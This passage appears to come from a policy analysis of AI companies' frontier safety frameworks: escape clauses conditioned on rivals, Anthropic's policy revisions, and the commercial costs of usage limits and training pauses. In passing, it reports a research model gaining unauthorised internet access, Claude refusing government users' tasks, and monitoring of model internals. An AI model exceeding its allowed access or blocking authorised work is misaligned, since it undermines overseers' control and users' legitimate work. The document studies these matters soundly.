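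G42, Naver and Cohere have published frameworks despite being well behind the leading developers, and METR offers a sample framework for companies that haven't reached the frontier. Distance from the frontier may affect what a framework contains more than whether a company publishes one. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code. These are sensible concerns for a company selling AI to businesses, but addressing them doesn't require Cohere to say when it would stop developing a model.

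### Meta and xAI: belief is a poor guide

Meta and xAI both build very capable models, and both signed in May 2024. Meta published on time and promised to stop development in some circumstances, while xAI finished six months late with a heavily hedged document. Their leaders' opinions would have suggested the opposite. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and in 2024 put the chance of it going bad at 10–20%. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has described deception by AI as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said his company concentrates on the risks it sees today.

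Staffing is a more promising explanation. In July 2025, after missing its own May deadline for its revised framework, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had four people in technical safety teams. Three worked on research and model improvements, and one on immediate product safety. So few people could easily fall behind on a policy document while the company was preparing to release Grok 4.

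xAI could afford to train a frontier model, so the size of its safety team was a choice. A company racing to catch up might well hire engineers to build models before it hires people to write limits for them. In that case, competition would explain the small staff, and listing the two as separate explanations would be misleading. Magic, another start-up, published its framework in July 2024, before it had signed.

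xAI's deleted thresholds are more revealing than its lateness. Rivals had been able to read them since February, so removing them in August hid nothing, but it did free xAI from limits that Grok 4 had already exceeded. Whatever the reason for the change, the saving must have come from dropping the constraint and not from keeping it secret.

### Mistral: doubts about the danger

According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme AI risks "distraction tactics" and argued that some large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would lock out smaller competitors. He has also said that the debate about existential risk has little scientific evidence behind it.

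Although Mensch was not explaining why Mistral has no framework, a company that holds his view would see little value in writing one. It might even think that a framework would help its larger rivals by supporting their case for regulation. That motive would be competitive, but different from the fear that rivals will overtake a company while it pauses. His scepticism doesn't explain why Mistral signed at all, though signing had almost no downside because there was no penalty for failing to follow through.

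If Mistral has already written a framework for regulators under the EU code of practice, it could publish it in a few minutes, so neither a shortage of staff nor unsettled science can explain why it hasn't. The remaining explanations would be that Mistral wants to keep the framework confidential or doesn't care about publishing it. If Mistral hasn't written one, almost every explanation is still possible.

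Meta refused to sign the EU code but published the framework it had promised in Seoul. It may have preferred a document whose wording it controlled to one that had to meet a regulator's criteria. That preference could reflect concern about legal exposure, but Meta's choice could also reflect a general dislike of regulation.

### Open models

Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and TII, five of the six signatories with no framework, have released models that anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall such a model if it later proves dangerous, so the developer can't honestly promise to withdraw it and has to find the danger before release.

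Releasing a model openly can mean extra testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave gpt-oss, its downloadable model, additional training on biological and cyber tasks to estimate how dangerous outsiders could make it. It didn't do this for GPT-5.5, which customers can use only through OpenAI's own service. A company that releases all its best models openly would face this extra work every time.

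Even so, openness alone can't explain the missing frameworks. Meta was releasing its strongest models for download when it published its framework, which has all the core elements on METR's list. The five signatories without frameworks are also all non-American, and none is a leading developer, so their openness may have had little to do with why they didn't publish.

### Does competition explain what frameworks leave out?

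In 2025 the leading companies mostly wrote the most detailed frameworks, and of the five leaders, only xAI had no condition for halting development. At first glance, then, competitive pressure explains the content of frameworks no better than it explains their timing. If it made companies vague, the leaders should have written the vaguest frameworks.

The frameworks are thin partly because the science of assessing AI risk is unsettled. Microsoft says in its framework that it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility at "a time of nascent and evolving understanding" of how to assess and manage frontier risks. Stelling and colleagues found weaknesses across the industry that fit this explanation. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it will tolerate, and most scored near zero for identifying unknown risks. On the danger that people lose control of an AI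 system, companies typically described research they hoped to do, rather than safeguards.

Other omissions have no scientific excuse. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues note that in other dangerous industries, such roles help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. A company might leave them out to avoid that constraint, or because it is young and has not yet set them up.

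Cost seems to matter as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary promises, in which companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. Companies concerned mainly about rivals should have been keen to protect their weights, the files a rival would most like to steal. The expense of security may explain the poor result, though some companies may have improved their security without saying so.

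The role of legal risk is hard to assess. California can now fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies good reason to write "may" instead of "will". But that law took effect in January 2026, so it can't have shaped frameworks published in February 2025, although companies may already have worried about accusations of misleading the public. The prospect of enforcement evidently didn't make Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI write less, since the Future of Life Institute found that they published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

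TechNet, an industry group representing Google, made the most explicit argument about rivals. According to the Future of Life Institute, it opposed the Californian bill partly because the bill's disclosure and reporting requirements could expose trade secrets. Google had published its own framework more than a year earlier. Google could consistently consider a framework safe to publish and incident reports too revealing, so TechNet's objection does little to explain why other companies published no framework.

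Competition explains later changes better than it explains the first editions, because the companies themselves mention rivals and readers don't have to infer the motive from a publication date. According to the Future of Life Institute, some of the four leaders that weakened or dropped their promises to pause cited conditions tied to competitors. Stelling and colleagues also found several companies measuring risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry without any company appearing reckless.

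Promises to pause became harder to keep as models improved. By 2026, some companies had models at or near a dangerous level of capability, and keeping the promise could mean halting work while a rival continued. A company without rivals might also regret such a promise, because idle computers and delayed products cost money, but it would have no reason to make its pause depend on what others did.

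### What twenty companies can show

All five leading developers published a framework, compared with seven of the other fifteen signatories. With only twenty signatories, this difference may be weak evidence that leading developers were more likely to publish. If being a leader made no difference, all five would still be among the twelve publishers about 5% of the time.

Nationality predicts which signatories published just as well as being ahead does. Nine of the eleven American signatories published, against three of the nine others. A gap at least that large in favour of the Americans would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Since all five leaders are American, these figures can't show whether a company published because it was ahead or because of where it was based.

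The results also depend on how one classifies a few awkward cases. Counting IBM's and Samsung's substitutes as frameworks would raise the number of publishers to fourteen and change the 5% to 13%. Testing eight explanations on the same twenty companies also creates a fair chance of finding a meaningless pattern.

The evidence is also limited by the single deadline. Every original signatory had the same nine months, the same lack of a penalty and the same change of political mood at the end, so their publication dates can't be used to separate the effects of these conditions. Even this limited evidence counts against the simplest racing account, which predicts that the leaders would publish least. A more modest account, in which competition makes companies reluctant to keep burdensome promises, remains plausible for xAI and for the leaders' later retreats, but it has much less support as an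 explanation of why Zhipu and Mistral published nothing.

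## How do safety policies allow for what rivals do?

A developer that fears falling behind while it pauses can make the commitments in its safety framework depend on what rivals do. An escape clause lets it loosen its safeguards if rivals proceed without comparable ones. A conditional commitment takes effect only if rivals meet a stated standard, or if the developer holds a clear lead. OpenAI adopted an escape clause in 2025. Anthropic had one too, but replaced it with conditional commitments in February 2026. The change provoked a dispute over whether rivals' conduct can justify a weaker promise.

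### OpenAI's escape clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a short section on "marginal risk". It covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. Such a model would endanger the world whatever OpenAI did, so OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, on four conditions:

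- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The summary in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the same four conditions but mentions only a rival that releases a dangerous system. The framework itself also covers a rival that has developed such a system but not released it. OpenAI would find development much harder to confirm than release, and outsiders could hardly check it.

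The duty to acknowledge the change helps outsiders most, because they would learn that OpenAI had used the clause. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose a reckless rival has raised the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points, and looser safeguards at OpenAI would add half a point. OpenAI might not consider that increase meaningful. If ten developers reasoned the same way and each added half a point, the chance of a disaster would rise by another five points.

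OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, based partly on the risk that other companies' models already pose. The four conditions don't apply to that judgement, so a rival's weak safeguards could help a model get ordinary approval with no announcement.

### The clause after OpenAI's 2026 changes

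In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still working on the update when Astra did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes stricter monitoring and security but doesn't mention the escape clause. Two weeks later, when OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, it linked to the April 2025 framework, so the clause was apparently still in force.

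On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which organises its rules by stage of a model's life, from research to public release. None of its headings concerns other developers, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI has dropped its clause about them. The company could keep the clause in the Preparedness Framework and leave it out of a document about containment and monitoring.

OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with Californian and European law. It bars the release of a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, with no exception for rivals' conduct. But OpenAI continues to use the Preparedness Framework alongside it.

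OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company change what counts as a sufficient safeguard if a rival is careless. A reader of OpenAI's public statements could easily miss this clause. When the company promises to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, it says the framework requires this but doesn't mention that the standard can change.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

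Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework treats certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless all the relevant companies adopted them. The company says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar safeguards. This gives it more discretion than OpenAI has under its clause, because Google DeepMind could withhold a safeguard from the start without first confirming, as OpenAI must, that a rival has been careless.

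Meta and Microsoft allow for rivals less directly, through the way they measure risk. In its 2025 framework, Meta reserves its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once a rival's model can do the same, Meta's promise to stop development might not apply. Microsoft considers how much a model adds beyond existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Neither company would have to announce an exception, because the risk rating would be lower.

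xAI hardly needs an escape clause. Its hedged promise to shut down a system covers only "unjustifiable" risks, and it could presumably count a rival's progress as a justification.

These provisions qualify the tallies of companies that have promised to stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* credited eight companies with conditions for halting development, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, each of which had left itself some room to take rivals' actions into account.

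### Anthropic's exceptions of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to become too capable for the safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces how the exceptions to that promise grew.

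Under the 2023 exception, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, in a situation where AI would help to stop that actor. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have qualified.

The second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, had a much broader exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. If it did so, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. The new clause did not require a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. It was also easier to trigger than the one OpenAI wrote six months later, because Anthropic could act on a forecast that a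 rival would soon pass a threshold.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years. The table combines that changelog with the exceptions that Williams and Freund describe.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy, with an exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexible tests and safeguards; broader exception for careless rivals |
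| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; two separate thresholds for automating AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No implied unilateral pause; new conditional commitments and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may pause even if no conditional commitment applies |
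| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, to request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated research; duty to disclose that a report has redactions |

A company that can amend its own policy doesn't need an escape clause to weaken it. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic narrowed a security requirement without referring to rivals, arguing that the threats in question didn't call for protection against insiders. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The main use of an escape clause is to let outsiders know in advance which reason the company would accept for lowering its safeguards, and what it would owe them if it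 did.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies its new approach by citing "a collective action problem" in which the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

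The policy now lists two sets of safeguards. Anthropic plans to adopt the first whatever its rivals do. It recommends the second, more demanding set to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For models that could help create new kinds of biological weapons, the policy recommends that the industry have security strong enough to protect model weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which are designed to stop less capable attackers, and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats.

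Anthropic withdrew promises about future safeguards, including the promise to pause if they weren't ready. As Williams and Freund point out, it didn't remove any safeguard it already had.

At the same time, Anthropic promised to publish more, including a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report is to assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and will grade itself against them. Its collective action argument is therefore about what a company loses by pausing, and is not a reason for a company to say less about its risks.

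Anthropic can still go ahead with a dangerous model by arguing that rivals' models pose much the same risk. If it does so when it considers the industry-wide risk high, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the report. These duties resemble the conditions in OpenAI's clause, except that Anthropic doesn't have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

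### Could an outsider tell that a promise applies?

Appendix A of version 3.4 describes three scenarios in which Anthropic would do more than its own plan requires.

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
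| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument | To delay as needed until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs overall |
| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means that either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. The first two promises don't apply below that level.

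In the first scenario, an outsider could probably learn about Anthropic's model, because Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed. But the scenario also depends on what competitors will soon develop, and neither outsiders nor Anthropic can see most of their unreleased work. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rumour about a rival might end it. If Anthropic released its model without delay, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had broken the promise or had concluded that a competitor was close.

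The second scenario is even harder to verify, because it depends on the safeguards of every relevant competitor. If there are four, and each independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four do is only 41%. A competitor that publishes nothing can also prevent the promise from taking effect, even if it is careful in private, because Anthropic needs strong evidence. Detailed safety documents from the other developers would help, but Anthropic would still decide which competitors are relevant and whether their arguments are strong enough.

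The third scenario is the easiest to check because it involves only one competitor and one safeguard. For example, OpenAI revealed in August 2026 that its new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. An outsider could ask whether Anthropic should match this, but would need to know how good Anthropic's own monitoring is and how much the change would cost. A claim of "significant effort" is also difficult to disprove.

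The appendix doesn't require Anthropic to announce that a scenario has begun or ended. The company also admits that it often won't have enough information to know, and will have to use its best judgement.

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because of close races in which at least one competitor is careless. None of the promises to delay covers such a race, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in one.

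### Starting strict or starting low

Williams and Freund describe the change as a shift in Anthropic's baseline. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

If every company knew exactly what its rivals were doing, the two approaches could lead to the same conduct, because "strict unless some rival is careless" and "strict only if every rival is careful" describe the same cases. But a company that can't tell whether its rivals are careful stays strict under the first rule and remains at the lower level under the second.

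The starting point can matter even if all the companies want the same outcome. In the assurance game, each company gets 4 if both are strict and 2 if neither is, while a company that is strict alone gets 0. If both begin strict and reserve the right to loosen, each sees the other being strict, has no reason to loosen, and gets 4. If both begin lax and promise to match any improvement, neither sees an improvement to match, so both stay lax and get 2 without breaking their promises.

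A single company that starts strict could break that deadlock, but it takes a risk. Suppose A and B play ten rounds. B starts low, and A doesn't know whether B will follow if A starts strict. If A also starts low, it gets 2 a round, or 20 in total. If A starts strict, it gets nothing until B either becomes strict too or proves that it won't, in which case A uses its exception.

| Rounds before A finds out | A's total if B matches | A's total if B doesn't | Starting strict pays if the chance of matching is above |
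|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 18 | 11% |
| 3 | 28 | 14 | 43% |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | Never |

A company that can quickly find out whether its rival has followed should start with a strict policy, even if it thinks the rival probably won't follow. If it would find out slowly, starting with a weaker policy is safer. An escape clause is therefore most useful to a company that can soon see what its rivals are doing, and rivals' safety disclosures help with that.

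The example assumes that A can loosen its limits and be no worse off than if it had never been strict. Anthropic argues that a developer that falls behind may not catch up, which would make starting strict less attractive. B might also be in a prisoner's dilemma, and so gain more by exploiting A's restraint than by matching it, at least in a single round.

Starting strict also makes it easier for outsiders to monitor a company. A company that uses an exception has to change something, and OpenAI's clause would require it to disclose that. But a company that fails to raise its safeguards when it should may carry on as before without anyone noticing.

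### The case for the new policy

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the development of version 3.0, argues that safety targets motivate a company when they are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with getting many teams to cooperate on making Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. But Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach the thresholds for the later safety levels within about two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without a pause, possibly of several years, or something almost as drastic.

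The old policy also put Anthropic's staff under pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A Risk Report has no such automatic consequence, so Karnofsky expects its writers to find it easier to be honest.

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but came to give the change qualified support. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. Pausing would mean falling behind. Relying on the escape clause would tempt Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep.

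A fourth option, arguably, was to keep the old promise and also publish the new reports and roadmap. Karnofsky answers that teams need to know whether to work towards achievable goals or towards whatever would make the risk very low, and that the old thresholds would have distorted the new reports. The first point is a good reason not to have two sets of targets. The second is a less convincing reason to drop the promise entirely, because an outside reviewer could also correct a distorted report. Version 3.4 requires such a review only when a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, or when the trust asks for one.

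### Objections to the change

Williams and Freund worry mainly that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release won't have the same effect. But they add that they had already doubted Anthropic would pause. Karnofsky goes further and argues that a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals, and that a company is more persuasive when it calls for restraint from the front of the race. OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training in August 2026 is a weak test of that prediction, because he was considering pauses that might last for years.

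Others objected that Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund reply that the escape clause had always made the promise conditional, though they fault Anthropic for not correcting the many people who understood it as binding. Karnofsky also regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Williams and Freund's reply works for the 2024 policy, whose footnote covered careless rivals, but it is weak for the first 13 months, when only an extreme emergency could have released Anthropic. Anyone who relied on the policy during that time had good reason to think that ordinary competition wouldn't change it.

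Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will use the change as cover for weakening their own policies without publishing more in return. Anthropic hopes that its reports and roadmap will set an example, and Karnofsky would like others to copy the whole approach, but a rival can copy only the weaker commitments. Version 3.0 can't have prompted every provision of this kind, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already made allowances for rivals in early 2025. Anthropic's broader exception of October 2024 came before both and is more likely to have been their model, although all three companies may have had the same worry independently.

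If no company can solve the problem alone, then by Anthropic's own reasoning it should push hard for regulation, and Williams and Freund think it has done less than that reasoning requires. Karnofsky replies that political support for sufficient regulation has been much weaker than he had hoped. But a company that has given up a unilateral promise because others won't act has more reason to try to change what they do, even if weak political support is a reason to expect little from advocacy. Version 3.4 lists advocacy among the ways Anthropic will promote its recommendations, but it requires a detailed account of that advocacy only after Anthropic has judged the industry-wide risk to be high and used its rivals' models to justify going ahead.

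### Is collective action an excuse?

A company could cite its rivals to escape a promise it wanted to drop anyway. The timing of version 3.0 gives this suspicion some support. Anthropic said the situation it feared hadn't arisen, and its existing footnote already covered that situation. Competition alone therefore doesn't explain why the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Karnofsky's other reasons explain the timing better. He said the old targets were already distorting the company's priorities and its judgement of risk.

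Competition does explain why those targets were so hard to keep to. Waiting several years for adequate security could lose a company without rivals mainly time and money, but a company with rivals could also lose its influence over how others build the technology. Anthropic's claim that this loss would make the world less safe assumes that it is more careful than whoever would overtake it and that it will stay so while keeping up with them. The second assumption is uncertain, because a developer that matches careless rivals to remain influential may become less careful itself.

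Karnofsky has also said that the current situation doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of a lone pause, so the situation he describes differs from that game only if those companies would prefer a race even to a slowdown that included everyone. In that case they and Anthropic would have a conflict of interest rather than a collective action problem, and no promise to match them would resolve it.

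Commitments that rivals could barely exploit are a fairer test of the excuse of competition. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. They think these steps would impose relatively little burden. Fear of falling behind is a poor reason to leave out a board vote, even if it can justify dropping a pause that might last for years.

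## What has publishing limits cost or earned the companies that did it?

In February 2026, the same month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it lost a major customer over usage limits that it kept. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models in ways the company did not allow. The dispute tests the claim that a company loses business to less restricted rivals if it publishes a limit and sticks to it. It is a poor guide to what a pause costs, because a usage limit controls what customers may do with a finished model, while a safety framework controls how the developer builds and releases models.

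### Two exceptions for the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It was willing to allow every lawful use of Claude except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted no exceptions. Anthropic said the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", according to TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*.

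In late February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk. The government had previously reserved that label for American adversaries, according to *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), an analysis from the Indian policy institute Takshashila. The Next Web (2026) reported that defence contractors had to certify that they didn't use Claude in their Pentagon work. Hegseth implied that they couldn't do business with Anthropic at all. Anthropic replied that he had no legal authority to impose such a broad ban, and that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

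OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Sam Altman said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If the Pentagon insisted on being allowed any lawful use, these limits probably went little further than existing law. If they did go further, the Pentagon accepted much the same limits from a rival, so something other than the limits must explain why it punished Anthropic. According to Anthropic, OpenAI later described the deal as confusing.

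It is also hard to say how much OpenAI gained, because Google and xAI could have taken over the work too. In 2025 the Pentagon had given all three companies contracts with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's.

### The effect on Anthropic's business

The lost Pentagon contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size. The full $200 million, if paid in a single year, would have been about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February, roughly $14 billion. Annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by the time the company confidentially filed for a stock market listing, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*.

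Consumers seem to have reacted in Anthropic's favour. Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free downloads that weekend. But a free download brings in no money by itself. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, which may care more about whether the government will let them keep using Claude.

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. It said customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in such a filing, so this is only weak evidence that customers have left.

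Anthropic's rapid growth doesn't show that the dispute was harmless either, because total revenue can't separate the dispute's effects from the appeal of new models. Suppose defence contractors doubled their spending on Claude after February, while similar companies with no defence work tripled theirs. The label would then have cost Anthropic a third of what the contractors would otherwise have spent, even though their spending rose. This comparison could isolate the effect of the label if the two groups had been growing at the same rate beforehand, but it would miss any goodwill that Anthropic gained among both.

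### Did Anthropic pay for its limits or for its opinions?

Anthropic would have had much the same argument with the Pentagon if the limit had appeared only in a private contract. Publishing it affected the dispute only if the government was reacting to what Anthropic said in public, or if public statements made it harder for the company to compromise. Two federal courts have considered the government's motives and reached different conclusions.

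On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, calling the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but not to use other powers to punish a supplier for refusing its terms and criticising it publicly (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On this view, Anthropic lost a customer because of its limits, and the wider campaign against it was partly a penalty for speaking out.

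The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a separate law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users (opinion summarised in Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They also accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block authorised work (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A secret limit could have raised the same fear, perhaps more strongly, because the Pentagon would have discovered it only when Claude refused a task.

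The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely in late November, because the same court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

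*The Non-Proliferation Trap* suggests that Anthropic's warnings about danger also contributed. The company had helped persuade people that advanced AI was powerful enough to need strict controls, so the government could argue that the technology was too important to leave to a private company. This would be a cost of disclosing hazards. But the appeals court's reasoning was about whether the Pentagon could rely on Claude, which would be a concern even with a supplier that had never warned of any danger.

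Anthropic told investors that its public positions could lead to investigations, worse treatment in government contracts, and enforcement that similar rivals might not face, but that it would continue its advocacy, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. To show that speaking publicly itself hurt Anthropic, researchers would need to find a supplier that refused the same terms but kept quiet, and see whether the government treated it better.

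### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 are closer to what a safety framework requires. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It also slowed work on Astra. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI later described that incident and the new controls, including a ban on live internet access during frontier training.

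OpenAI has said the September pause hurt it competitively, but not by how much. If a leading model stays ahead of its rivals for about 90 days, and an 11-day pause delays its release by 11 days, the developer loses about 12% of its time in the lead. The loss would be smaller if staff used the pause for other work, and larger if a rival launched first and signed up customers on long contracts.

Anthropic, the most obvious beneficiary, doesn't appear to have gained. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that this was slow by Anthropic's standards and that the company struggled against OpenAI and others. He thinks Astra was impressive and users disliked several of Anthropic's models. So OpenAI had a fairly good quarter even though it slowed down.

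This is only weak evidence that pausing cost little. Customers in September were using models OpenAI had already trained, so a pause in training would affect sales only once a later model was delayed. Google or another developer may also have gained even though Anthropic did not. A proper test would compare OpenAI's release dates with the schedule it had before each pause and check whether customers waiting for the delayed model bought from someone else.

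Even if that test found a loss, most of it would come from the pause itself. To show that announcing the pause added to the loss, researchers would need a rival's plans from before and after 18 August.

### Anthropic slows down too

In August Anthropic said it didn't need to pause, but by the end of November it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay will last until at least January and is meant to address safety and security concerns. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial" and that the company moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

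News reports differ on what Anthropic stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A release pause would cost the company sales immediately, while a delay in pre-training wouldn't affect customers for months.

The delay counts against the view that no company will slow down unless the others are bound to do the same. In October Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's share filing that it would invite in outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down alone. Anthropic did slow down a month later. It may have been following OpenAI's example, or responding to what it had found in its own models. It may also have hoped the delay would help with legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's voluntary steps as moves towards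 principles he wants made law, and a company that has already accepted a limit is a more convincing advocate for it. Anthropic's internal plans from before August could show whether OpenAI's pauses affected this decision.

Anthropic may also be unusually willing to accept such costs. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An ordinary company might give up a limit to avoid much smaller costs.

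### Releases without a safety report

If publishing has a cost, companies that publish less should avoid some of it. Several companies have released models with a late safety report or none at all, and it is hard to find a case where this seriously harmed their business.

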